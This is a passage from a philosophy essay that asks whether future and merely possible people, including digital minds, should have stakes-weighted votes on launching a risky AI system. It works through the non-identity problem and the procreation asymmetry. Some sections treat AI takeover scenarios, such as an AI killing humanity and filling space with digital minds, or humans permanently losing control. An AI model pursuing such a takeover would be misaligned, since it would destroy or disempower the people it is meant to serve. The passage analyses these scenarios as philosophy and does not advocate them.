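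Even if it would be absurd for the unborn to outvote the living, that doesn't show which assumption to give up. One could deny that contingent people, whose existence depends on what we decide, have any stake at all. One could also grant them a stake but deny that their power must grow in proportion to their number, that their stakes count as much as ours, or that many small stakes should be added up against a few large ones.

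### Caps and discounts

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it essential that people with more at stake have more power, but they don't want their principle "cast in stone as an exact mathematical requisite". This leaves room for a cap on the total weight of the unborn. Suppose their angels may hold at most a quarter as much weight as the living do. If the living all want to launch, they win, however many people might come later. If the living disagree, angels holding the full quarter can secure a delay as long as more than 37.5% of the weight of the living supports it.

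A cap of this kind is attractive if we want the unborn to have influence without ruling us. But no cap makes the outcome of a conflict between a united living generation and the unborn depend on the facts. The unborn always lose if the cap is below the weight of the living, and always win, once there are enough of them, if it is above. In the launch case, the unborn reach a cap of one quarter at 4 billion future lives, so their vote has the same weight whether survival would bring 4 billion more people or 100 trillion. If it is 100 trillion, each has one 25,000th of the weight that the stakes-proportional principle would give her. This is difficult to square with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument, which derives proportional power from equal respect. The capped vote also doesn't track any total, so the theorem no longer protects it against circles.

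We could instead count each unborn person's stake for less than an equal stake of someone alive. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have rights, but less stringent ones than present people have. Floris thinks this rules out strong longtermism but leaves room for a moderate version. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suspect that the good of creating someone has less moral force than the good of helping someone who exists anyway, which would support a similar discount. If each unborn person counts for a tenth, the threshold in the launch case rises from 16 billion lives to 160 billion, or about 1,600 years of births. For the living to outvote 100 trillion future people, each future person's stake would have to count for less than 1/6,250 of a living person's equal stake. A right that weak is close to no right at all, so the unborn would still outvote the living under a moderate discount.

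A discount that grows with time is more effective. At 100 million births per year, any rate above 0.625% per year keeps the weighted number of future lives below 16 billion, even if humanity lasts forever. The living therefore outvote the unborn at a rate of 1% but lose at 0.5%. But at 1%, a person born in 1,000 years counts for about a 20,000th as much as one born today, although her date of birth has nothing to do with the size of her stake. If she is unlikely to exist, that is a good reason to count her for less, but the expected values already include the risk that humanity dies out first.

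### Refusing to add up small claims

The problem of many people with little at stake also arises among the living. Weighted votes kept every village school open when only two other villages could gain from closing it. But if a school is worth 100 units to the people around it and closing it would save every other village 2 units, sixty other villages would outvote them by 120 to 100. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to stop a majority with little at stake from imposing a great loss on a minority, but their weights only raise the number of people needed to do so.

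In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but only by making the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Curran explains this by restricting how we may add up complaints. A person has a complaint if she would be better off under another option, and the strength of the complaint depends on how much better off she would be. Some theories compare complaints only one by one, so the strongest complaint wins. Others let us add up smaller complaints when they are strong enough to be relevant to the larger one. Under these theories, we may save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but we may not prevent headaches instead, however many people would have them.

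Curran proposes a test for relevance, based on work by Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller complaint is relevant only if a person would be allowed to let someone else suffer the larger harm rather than bear the smaller one herself. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road. If he crosses to help, there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him. He isn't allowed to leave the child to choke, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to someone else's near-certain death.

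Curran then applies this to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that would almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But each of the 100 million could complain only of losing a five-in-ten-million reduction in their risk of death, which is about 21 minutes of expected life for someone with 80 years ahead. Curran concludes that the philanthropist must save the ten.

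One might reply that we should consider the people who would actually die, whose complaints are as strong as any patient's. Curran calls this the ex-post perspective and argues that it works only when the risks to different people are independent. If each of the 100 million faced the risk separately, the philanthropist could expect to save about 50 of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none, so his money would almost certainly save no one, and he must discount each of the 100 million possible deaths by 99.99995%.

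Curran's argument is a good reply to someone who wants the living to give up a lot for a very slightly safer future. Future people's complaints are weak in her argument because the interventions she considers, such as a single donation, barely change the risk. The argument is less effective in the launch case, where launching adds 9 percentage points of risk.

If we compare complaints one by one, the living have the stronger claim, since each would lose 14.4 expected years by delay and no unborn person would lose more than 7.2 by launch. If we may add up relevant complaints, those of the unborn count as relevant if someone could refuse to bear a 9% risk of losing an 80-year life in order to give a stranger 14.4 more expected years. Surely she could, so we may add their complaints together, and the total favors delay whenever there are more than 16 billion of them. The ex-post perspective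 doesn't change this. A living person would complain of losing 20 years, discounted by 10% to 18, and an unborn person of losing 80 years, discounted by 91% to 7.2.

Limits of this kind can produce abrupt changes. If a complaint had to be at least a tenth as strong as a competing one to count, 100 trillion possible people would have no influence when a launch added 2.2 percentage points of risk but would decide the matter at 2.4. Theories that compare complaints one by one avoid this jump but face a different problem. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people, where the money to protect the city could instead save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet a strict ban on adding complaints together seems to require us to save Donald.

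Curran accepts that this would be hard to defend. She answers that a government runs many such schemes, which together can be almost certain to save people. She thinks this defence fails for projects against far-future catastrophes, because each changes the odds so little that it would take an impractical number of them. She admits that, unless we allow some adding up of complaints, the defence also doesn't work well for a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, which most people would still want to fund. She also sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that the number of future people is fixed, so she grants the unborn the same kind of complaint as the living. If complaints about never existing are weaker than complaints about dying, the case against adding them up is stronger than she claims.

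### Future people who aren't human

So far, the unborn have opposed the launch because they would never live if humanity went extinct, but this assumes that they would be human. Greaves and MacAskill also count as future people any non-biological descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status. They argue that the leading theories of mind allow consciousness in a computer, and that such minds would be easier to send across space and could exist in much larger numbers. In the scenarios they take from Newberry, digital life raises the number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ on Earth, and from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵ if civilisation spreads across the Milky Way.

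An AI system that killed everyone might then create minds like these. Greaves and MacAskill note that in the classic account of an AI takeover, the system settles the stars in pursuit of its goals, and that the expected number of future beings is very large. Most possible future people would then lose nothing from human extinction, and some would exist only because of it.

In the launch case, suppose that if humanity goes extinct, whether because of a launch or a delay, the AI system creates digital minds that would not exist if humanity survived, each with a life as good as 80 human years. A launch then raises each mind's chance of existing by 9 percentage points, so its angel casts a vote of 7.2 for launch, which exactly cancels one unborn human's vote against it. If 100 trillion humans would follow our survival and 10¹⁸ digital minds would follow our extinction, the digital minds outnumber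 the humans by 10,000 to 1, and the launch wins even if the living also oppose it.

If humans would also create digital minds, the two groups might come close to balancing. The outcome would then depend on which future was slightly larger or slightly happier. In a future of 10²⁴ lives, a difference of 1% is 10²² lives, far more than the 8 billion votes of people alive now. The quality of those lives matters too, and Greaves and MacAskill don't assume it would be good. They think the value of a world run by an AI system would depend largely on its goals, and that a takeover could be as bad as extinction or worse. Vast numbers of minds with miserable lives would vote against the launch.

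Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of "blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to create it. On the total view, that gamble can be right if the AIs would be numerous and happy enough. Anyone who shares his alarm needs to say which step of the argument for the gamble fails.

One could doubt that digital minds could have interests at all. In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that an AI system would have to meet standards of both agency and patiency, roughly the capacity to act and to have interests that matter morally, before it could join a democratic electorate. They are uncertain whether any ever will. A guardian angel can act for a digital mind, as she does for an unborn child, but she cannot give it interests. This empirical and philosophical doubt lowers the expected number of digital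 minds that count, but not to zero. With 10¹⁸ digital minds and 100 trillion humans to come, even a 1% chance that the digital minds are conscious gives them a hundred times the humans' weight.

Another option is to exclude them because they would exist only if we went extinct, but the same reasoning excludes the woman of 2150, who would exist only if we survived. Excluding both leaves the unborn without a vote, and in the invented case the living then launch anyway. A third option is to restrict the electorate to human beings, living and unborn. This restores the majority for delay, but it finds no support in the stakes-proportional principle, which gives power to anyone with something to lose. The restriction needs a separate defense, perhaps based on solidarity, which Miller prefers as a basis for deciding who belongs.

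## Does it matter that AI decisions change who will be born?

In the launch case, the same people would be born later whether the living launched the AI system or delayed it. That assumption kept the arithmetic simple, but almost any large decision changes who will be born. Because of this difficulty, called the non-identity problem, some philosophers conclude that people in the distant future have no complaint about anything we do now.

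### How a policy changes who is conceived

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* set out the problem a year before his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it famous. The paper compares two disasters. In one, a technician lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later, killing and injuring thousands of people. His laziness doesn't affect who is born in the meantime, so the victims would still have been born, and would have escaped the leak, if he had done his job. In the other, a community picks the riskier of two energy policies. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then a similar disaster kills and injures thousands.

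The risky policy affects who is born. If your parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, a different sperm and egg would have met, and the child would not have been you. The policy makes people slightly richer for two centuries, so they marry different partners, and couples who would have married anyway have their children at different times. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which took television off the air an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows over time, until nobody alive would have been born under the safer policy.

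Unlike the technician's victims, the victims of the risky policy can't say that the choice was worse for them. They would never have existed under the safe policy, and their lives are worth living despite the disaster. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, nobody did wrong by choosing the risky policy.

A decision to launch or delay a powerful AI system would disturb daily life far more than an hour without television. It could change which jobs exist, where people move for work and whom they meet there, and couples who expected to live 20 years longer might well put off having children. The group of necessary future people, those who will be born whatever we decide, is therefore even smaller than it first seemed, since a child born three years after the decision may owe her existence to it.

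How fast the two populations diverge depends on which options we compare. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* makes this point about climate policy, in reply to Jörg Tremmel's claim that the non-identity effect is insignificant. Some choices about AI may barely change who is born. If an engineer leaves a flaw in a system and nobody notices for 50 years, the flaw hurts people who would have existed anyway, like the technician's leak. The non-identity problem arises when a decision changes how people live long before the harm arrives, as most decisions worth voting on do.

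### Extinction and loss of control

Suppose survival would bring 100 billion future people, but which people are born depends on what the living choose. Someone who would be born only after a launch has 0.90 × 80 = 72 expected years of life if we launch, and someone who would be born only after a delay has 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 if we delay. Each has none under the other choice. If the answer to the existential question is yes, both groups have stakes, and their angels vote for opposite choices.

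| Votes of future people | Same 100 billion either way | Two different groups of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| For launch | 0 | 7,200 billion |
| For delay | 720 billion | 7,920 billion |
| Lead for delay | 720 billion | 720 billion |

The lead is still 7.2 per head, which in total exceeds the 115.2 billion votes of the living. If the answer is no, neither group has a stake and the living launch, as they did when the same people would have been born either way. So where extinction is the only danger to future people, changing which of them are born doesn't change who wins.

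The effect of AI decisions on who will be born can matter on theories that don't add up small claims. If the same people would be born either way, the living have the strongest individual claims, at 14.4 years against 7.2 for future people. If different people would be born, the strongest claim belongs to someone who would be born only after a delay and has 79.2 years to lose. But this assumes that each option settles exactly who will be born, and neither does. Any particular possible person has a tiny chance of ever being conceived, so her expected stake is also tiny, and the living again have the strongest claims. The total of everyone's expected stakes is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how many possible people the chances are spread across.

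Extinction would leave no later people to complain. People also fear that AI systems could permanently take control from humans while humans live on. The non-identity problem threatens the claim of the survivors' descendants, even though one would expect theirs to be the firmer claim because they will exist and may resent what we did.

In a variant of the launch case, launching carries no risk of extinction and gives each of the 8 billion living people 20 more years. But humans lose control for good, and the 100 billion people born later have lives worth only 30 units each. If we delay, 100 billion people have lives worth 80 units each. The living cast 160 billion votes for launch.

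| Answer to the existential question | Same future people either way | Different future people |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Delay wins, 5,000 billion to 160 billion | Delay wins, 8,000 billion to 3,160 billion |
| Negative or middle | Delay wins, 5,000 billion to 160 billion | Launch wins, 160 billion to 0 |

If the same people would be born either way, we don't need to answer the existential question, because each of them would be 50 units worse off. But if different people would be born, the negative and middle answers eliminate all these stakes, so the living can do as they please.

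Answering yes restores the majority for delay, but in an odd way. A woman born in 2150 under the control of AI systems has a life worth 30 units, so her angel votes for the launch that put her there. The only future people whose angels vote against the launch are those who will never exist if it goes ahead.

### Are people in the distant future affected at all?

Political theorists disagree about whether the all-affected principle can include people who don't exist yet. One objection is that the principle demands the impossible, since our decisions affect future people and we cannot include them. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Tännsjö replies that the non-identity problem helps the principle, because political decisions of any significant size do not affect people more than a few generations away. Clare Heyward took up the question in 2008.

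He argues that the existence of almost everyone that far in the future depends on what we decide, and that any exceptions will probably live too far from the consequences to feel them. The people who do live will exist because of our decisions, and people who never live cannot be affected.

Several critics told Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, share an interest in our storing nuclear waste safely. He answers that each of them, if her life is worth living, must be glad we stored it as we did, and that it is hard to believe they share an interest that none of them holds individually. He still thinks careless storage is wrong, but not because it wrongs them.

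This depends on the negative answer, or something close to it. Tännsjö also considers giving every possible person a proxy whose vote is weighted by that person's stake. He finds, as Arrhenius later did in Bowman's collection, that this leads to total utilitarianism. As a total utilitarian, he has no objection in principle, but he thinks the idea is fanciful and would rather have the living vote on what is morally right.

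Tännsjö's argument also has little bearing on the near future. If humans lost control of AI in 20 years, a girl who is five today would live under the result for most of her life, and she already exists, whatever we decide. Tännsjö allows for our ordinary concern for children and grandchildren, but he dismisses the claims of people born much later, who would make up nearly all the victims of a permanent loss of control.

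### Comparing futures instead of people

Parfit still objected to the risky policy, and he thought the objection was probably just as strong as if the policy had been worse for particular people. He tested this by imagining two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that gives their children a disability. The other would find women with a different, temporary condition and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Each would lead to 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the treatment would be worse for particular children, but cancelling the advice would be worse for no child, because women who didn't wait would have different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

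Parfit proposed that when two futures contain equally many people, it is bad to end up with the one whose people have worse lives, even if they are different people. On this principle, the loss of control is bad because 100 billion people get 30 units of welfare instead of 80. The principle doesn't apply to extinction, where the numbers differ, and Parfit left open what a wider principle would be. The total view covers both cases but leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view, on which the best future has the highest average welfare, also covers the loss of control. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that the average view forbids having a very happy child if everyone else is even happier.

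The bigger difficulty for giving future people a say in the decision is that these principles compare futures but don't account for whose claim is at stake. Parfit says in a footnote that his conclusions don't apply to relations that hold only between particular people, such as promising, friendship and a politician's representation of voters. Someone who accepts his reply can tell living people that launching would be worse and that they ought to vote against it, but can't identify anyone whose vote is missing.

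Parfit admitted that with people who didn't share his intuitions, he would be tempted to suppress the argument so that they would not come to care less about the distant future. David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion that such choices are not wrong. He thinks they seem wrong only because we confuse them with ordinary cases, in which people usually have bad lives because someone made them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have read Parfit keep the distinction in mind and still find depleting the earth's resources wrong.

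### Rights and minimum standards

A choice can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right against discrimination. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, likewise holds that the rights of future people can bind us despite the non-identity problem. If people have a right to govern themselves, a launch that hands control to AI systems violates the rights of everyone born afterwards, even if they would never have been born without it.

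Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive have in effect waived such a right. Similarly, we don't think a surgeon wrongs an unconscious patient by operating to save her life. Another objection is that appealing to rights makes too many acts wrong. Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to have a child and hand it over as a slave. They seem to violate the child's right not to be a slave. But an enslaved couple with no means of escape who have a child seem to violate the same right, and few people would say that the enslaved couple act wrongly. After a permanent loss of control to AI, every parent would be in a position similar to theirs.

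One version of the reply is that the cases differ because the couple with the contract exploit their child. They profit from the child's slavery, while the enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's. This fits our case well, since the living would gain 20 years each from an arrangement that later people have to live under. It fits less well if the living lose control of AI through carelessness and gain nothing.

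Other theorists replace rights with a minimum standard, so that a person has a complaint if her life falls below it, whatever the alternative would have been. If we set the standard at 50 units, each person born after the loss of control falls 20 short, and their complaints total 2,000 billion units against 160 billion for the living. The complaints then favor delay, and nobody has to answer the existential question. But if we set the standard at 25, the people born after the loss of control have no complaint, and it is hard to see what would determine the right number. With the standard at 50, a launch that led to extinction would give no future person a complaint, while one that left 100 billion people with lives at 49 units would give each of them one. Rights and standards therefore protect people who live after a loss of control, but not those who never live because of extinction.

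### Harm without being worse off

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman change the idea of harm instead. In Shiffrin's example, a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift hits you on the head. She thinks this harms you even though you end up richer. Harman holds that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or early death, harms her even if she would not otherwise have been better off. On these accounts, the risky policy harms its victims even though they would not have existed without it.

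Such harms are easy to justify, however. Parfit discusses a surgeon who saves your sight but leaves a scar on your face, and who deserves no blame for the scar. Harman answers that creating a child with a painful condition is wrong when the parents could instead have had another child with the same benefits and without the harm. Mogensen objects in *Staking Our Future* that a doctor who can save only one of two patients isn't obliged to choose the one whose recovery would be painless.

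Children born with serious genetic disorders have sued because negligent medical staff failed to warn their parents, who could have had a different child. Most courts have felt forced to reject these claims because the child has a life worth living and would otherwise not have existed, so the child is not worse off. The stakes-proportional principle measures a person's interest by the same kind of comparison, so it would need a new definition of a stake to include Harman's harms. Even then it might miss the people we are worried about, because a comfortable life under the control of AI systems could be free of pain, disease and early death, and its only defect might be that humans no longer decide anything important.

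### Claims held by a class

Perhaps future people have claims as a class. Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* describes a proposal to give rights to future persons as types (human beings in general) rather than as tokens (particular individuals). A related proposal, by Caspar Hare and others, compares people under a shared description. "The people alive in 2150" will be worse off after the loss of control than after a delay, even though the phrase refers to different people in each future.

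Parfit doubted that any familiar moral principle connects a claim about whoever fits a description with a wrong to a particular person. If a government replaced its tenants with richer ones, "the tenants" would be better off, but no individual tenant would have gained anything. Appealing to such descriptions also fails for extinction, because if humanity has died out, nobody fits the description "the people alive in 2150".

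Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Environmental Ethics*, argues that we must give moral weight to *Homo sapiens* as a whole, which exists now and could lose its future. The species would then have a stake in preventing extinction, without any appeal to merely possible people. But applying the stakes-proportional principle requires knowing how large that stake is, and it is unclear how a species could have a level of welfare apart from that of its members. If the species got the weight of a single person, it would hardly affect a vote among 8.3 billion.

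Another reply, made by some philosophers, is that before we choose, a possible person is no more likely to exist under the bad choice than under the good one. In the loss-of-control case, any particular possible person has about the same minute chance of being born in 2150 whether we launch or delay, but she can expect a much better life if we delay, so the launch is worse for her, judged in advance. This reply fits a principle that already uses expected stakes, and the tiny stakes of all the possible people add up to the same 5,000 billion votes for delay.

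The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reply covers only some cases. It doesn't help a child whose mother would have produced a different egg if she had waited several years, since that child could hardly have existed otherwise. It also doesn't settle anything about extinction, where the options differ in the chance of being born. But it offers people who reject the affirmative answer a way to count those who would live under AI control.

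### Better without being required

Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough value is at stake, we ought simply to do what is best, and that the far future contains enough value to decide most such questions. In response, Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, grants that improving the far future would be better, but doubts that we have a duty to do it.

Mogensen imagines Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Most people think she ought to wait. But she would be allowed to have the blind child if her only alternative were no child, and to have no child if her only alternative were the sighted one. He asks why it should then be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one.

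He admits that permissions don't always combine in this way. You may break a lunch date to risk your life saving a stranger, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Still, he thinks anyone who condemns Hiroko must give an explanation, and he finds none that works.

One could reply that far more is at stake in the future of humanity than in one pregnancy. Mogensen answers that if Hiroko may choose the worse option once, she may choose it every time the choice comes up, and the total loss of value can then grow without limit. This inference looks weak. You may decline to give to charity on any given occasion, but it doesn't follow that you may resolve never to give.

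Mogensen explains his verdict by distinguishing a reason's power to justify an act that would otherwise be wrong from its power to require an act that would otherwise be optional. On the view he explores, the good in a new person's life can justify a great deal but never requires us to create her. On this view, couples may have a child who will burden others, but they don't have to. Humanity may also continue even though some future lives will be terrible, because the good lives justify it.

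In the launch case, this view would allow the living to give up 20 years each so that later people have better lives, or live at all, but it would not require them to do so for those people's sake. If the good in future lives can never require anything of us, it is hard to see how it could require us to share power with the people who would live them. The living would still owe it to each other, and to children already alive, not to gamble with their lives.

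Mogensen considers choices that raise the average welfare of future people without much changing their number. He expects that such choices will mostly replace well-off people with even better-off people, and that our sense of duty is weakest in those cases. A permanent loss of control could instead leave people below any ordinary standard of a decent life, and our sense of duty is much stronger there. He is deeply sceptical that any standard of normality deserves that much moral weight, but he leaves the question open. He also accepts that we may be obliged not to create lives full of suffering.

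## If only bad lives give future people a claim, does extinction protect them?

Many people think it would be seriously wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but see nothing wrong in choosing not to have a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Narveson first discussed it in 1967 and McMahan named it in 1981, according to Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), a dissertation that defends it. In Frick's version, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

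The intuition is hard to give up. Frick reports that Broome still felt its pull after almost fifteen years of arguing against it. Broome also noticed how much we rely on it. When a government estimates the benefits of safer roads, it counts the years of life added for the people it saves but ignores their descendants, who will usually have far more well-being in total than the people saved.

Frick defends this strong form but mentions weaker ones. On one, we have some reason to create people with good lives, but it is much weaker than our reason not to create people with bad lives or our reason to give the same benefit to someone already alive. Another limits the indifference to lives below a certain level, so we would have a reason to create someone whose life would be superb.

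If we apply the strong form to stakes, future people have a claim on our decisions only if their lives would be bad. The woman of 2150, whose life would be worth 100 units, loses her vote. A man born in the same year to a life of agony keeps his. His guardian angel will vote for whatever makes his birth less likely, and human extinction would make it very unlikely.

### Why only bad lives would count

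The usual explanation, as Thomas (2019) puts it in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, is that if we create someone whose life is bad, she can complain about what we did, but if we don't create someone who would have been happy, nobody is there to complain. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines one button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness, and another that would create Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering. Pummer thinks we may leave Eve's button alone but must not press Zeke's.

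On this approach, we ask who could complain about each option if we chose it. We can ask this before deciding, which avoids the actualist's problem with stakes that appear only after the choice. But the approach makes extinction look good for the unborn. If humanity survives, anyone with a miserable life could complain that we allowed that life, whereas if humanity dies out, only the people killed have a complaint. Pummer still thinks there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible people.

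Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry is hard to defend if we think of well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He compares having children with making promises. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have reason to make sure that anyone we create has a life worth living. A couple can meet this condition by having a happy child or no child, but if any child of theirs would be miserable, they can meet it only by having none.

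Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promising fails. Even if the comparison holds, we can always satisfy the condition by creating nobody, so it gives humanity no reason to continue. With billions of people still to be born, we could hardly continue without breaking the condition for someone. Frick replies that the asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's survival, which he bases on the value of humanity itself rather than on what possible people would gain.

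David Benatar defends a stronger asymmetry in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Never existing therefore avoids all the pain in a life without depriving anyone of its pleasure, so coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains any pain. Benatar concludes that humanity should die out, though by people no longer having children rather than by killing.

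Pummer finds this deeply implausible. It implies that we would wrong Amy by creating her with sixty happy years and six months of suffering. Benatar also has to explain why an absence can be good without being good for anyone, but can be bad only if it is bad for someone. His best answer is that treating absences this way explains the ordinary asymmetry, which many of his critics accept. But the appeal to complaints also explains that asymmetry, without condemning nearly every birth.

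### Angels who vote for extinction

The strong form gives an awkward result in the launch case if we remove the 20 extra years of life that the living would gain. They then have 40 years left if humanity survives, whichever option they choose, so launching only adds danger for them. Suppose also that some people born later would have lives worth −80, as bad as an ordinary life is good.

| | Launch now | Delay | Difference |
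|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Expected years for each living person | 0.90 × 40 = 36 | 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 | 3.6 for delay |
| Expected welfare of each miserable future person | 0.90 × −80 = −72 | 0.99 × −80 = −79.2 | 7.2 for launch |

The 8 billion living people cast 28.8 billion votes for delay. For each future person whose life would be miserable, an angel casts 7.2 votes for launch, because extinction would prevent that life. Launch therefore wins if there would be more than 4 billion such people (28.8 billion ÷ 7.2).

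If survival would bring 100 billion future people, 4 billion miserable lives would be 4% of them. The other 96% could have wonderful lives, but on the strong form of the view they have no votes. Humanity would then choose the launch, the option likelier to end it, even if everyone alive opposed it. If survival would bring 100 trillion people, as in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, one miserable life in 25,000 would be enough to produce the same result.

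The misery doesn't have to be so extreme, because the total is what matters. Forty billion people with lives worth −8 would have the same effect as 4 billion with lives worth −80. On Benatar's view, even the suffering in good lives counts. If every future person had only six months of suffering, their angels would outvote the living once there were more than 640 billion future people.

The weak form is much less vulnerable. The table below shows how many of the 100 billion people would have to be miserable for the launch to be the better choice, if the rest had lives worth 80.

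| Weight given to a good life | Miserable people needed |
|---|---|
| None (strong form) | 4 billion |
| A tenth | 12.7 billion |
| A half | 36 billion |
| Full weight (total view) | 52 billion |

So someone who thinks good lives count for only a little can still oppose extinction, unless a large minority of future people would be miserable. Someone who answers no to the existential question avoids the result altogether, since nobody then has a stake in not being born. But that answer also removes the claim of the child who is certain to suffer, and most people accept the asymmetry because of that child.

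### Letting good lives offset bad ones

Defenders of the strong form can also give weight to good lives without implying a duty to create them. Thomas considers a choice between creating nobody and creating three people, Eve and Cain with lives worth 10 each and Abel with a life worth −1. On a theory that simply minimises harm, we should create nobody, because only Abel's life generates a complaint. Thomas rejects this and thinks the good in Eve's and Cain's lives can justify creating all three, even though it can't require us to. Mogensen used the same distinction between justifying and requiring.

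Thomas supports this with an argument about risk. Suppose Eve would have a life worth 100, apart from a minute chance that it would be worth −1. If we have to minimise expected harm, we may not create her, because the large chance of a good life does not offset the small chance of a bad one. Since any child might have a miserable life, it would always be wrong on this view to have children. Thomas thinks the natural alternative is that we may create people whose lives will be good in expectation.

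He then imagines creating Ann, Bea and Cat under uncertainty. In each of three possible outcomes, a different one of them has a life worth −1 and the other two have lives worth 10. Each woman seems to face the same kind of gamble as Eve. Yet whatever happens, we will have created two good lives and one bad one, as with Eve, Cain and Abel. It is hard to allow the gamble but forbid the certain mixture. Someone who rejects offsetting between people therefore comes under pressure to deny that one person's chance of a good life can offset her risk of a bad one, and so to oppose almost all births.

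Thomas generalizes this with three principles. Under the first, two choices should get the same verdict if they offer each person the same chances of the same results. Under the second, they should get the same verdict if, in every possible state of the world, the same number of people face each pair of results. Under the third, adding people with identical interests to a choice shouldn't change the verdict. He proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts about choices without risk determine its verdicts about risky ones. So a defender of the asymmetry who accepts the principles can't avoid the awkward result by adopting a special attitude to risk.

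Thomas distinguishes a soft and a hard form of the asymmetry. Good new lives can offset bad ones on both forms, but only on the soft form can they also justify costs to people who exist anyway. If 5 billion of the 100 billion future people would be miserable, their angels have 36 billion votes for launch, against the living's 28.8 billion for delay. On the soft form, the 95 billion good lives can cancel this 7.2 billion lead but can't create a lead for delay, so either option is permissible. On the hard form, the good lives cancel the claims of the miserable but not those of the living, so we ought to delay. On both forms, we ought to launch only if more than 52 billion people would be miserable.

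Offsetting stops the angels of a small minority from forcing humanity's extinction, but it is hard to turn into a voting rule. The angels of happy people would get votes that could cancel other votes but never win. The stakes-proportional principle doesn't allow such votes, because it gives happy people full votes if they have a stake and none if they don't. Offsetting makes better sense as a rule about what we may do than about who has power.

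It also requires one person's happiness to make up for another's misery. Pummer imagines creating Albert, who has sixty happy years, and Zara, who has six months of suffering and no happiness. Many people would think this wrong, although they would accept one person, Amy, having both the happiness and the suffering. Pummer thinks ruling out every such trade would be too extreme, since that would forbid creating billions of very happy people on an uninhabited planet if it also meant creating one slightly miserable person. But he doubts that any number of barely happy people could justify creating Zeke.

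Pummer is more willing to set aside suffering within a good life. He imagines a button that would save a stranger called Fred from a broken toe and also create Amy, whose happy life would include six months of suffering much worse than a broken toe. He thinks we are required to press it, because Amy's happiness silences the claim that her suffering would otherwise give her. On this view, Benatar could not count the suffering in ordinary lives in favor of extinction, but he could still count the claims of people whose lives are miserable overall.

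### Can new lives excuse a loss to the living?

If good lives can justify something bad, we need to know how much they can justify. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome asks what it could mean to say that adding a person with a good life is neutral. It must mean that the worlds with and without her can't be ranked and aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a world where she has 50 units of wellbeing and a world where she has 80 would both be as good as a world without her, and so as good as each other, which they aren't.

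This kind of neutrality can stop other goods and harms from making one future better or worse than another. Suppose a war takes a year of life from everyone alive but also leads to a billion extra people having good lives later. The loss is bad and the extra people are neutral, so the combination ought to be bad. But if adding a billion people already makes two futures impossible to rank, they may remain so after everyone alive loses a year, and then we can't say that the war made things worse. Most large policies change the size of later populations, so almost any harm could fail to count in this way. The same can happen to benefits. Thomas notes that on one theory that treats all extra lives as neutral, we are never required to create people, however much their existence would benefit everyone else.

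Defenders can reply that the asymmetry is about what we ought to choose and not about which outcome is better. Thomas compares three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Eve | Never exists | 105 | 125 |
| Cain | Never exists | 105 | 125 |

On the hard form, we ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because Adam gains and the others have good lives. We ought to choose option 3 over option 2, because the same people are better off on average. But we ought to choose option 1 over option 3, because Adam would otherwise lose 5 units and nobody is obliged to create Eve and Cain. Adding people never cancels out Adam's gains or losses, but the resulting preferences are circular.

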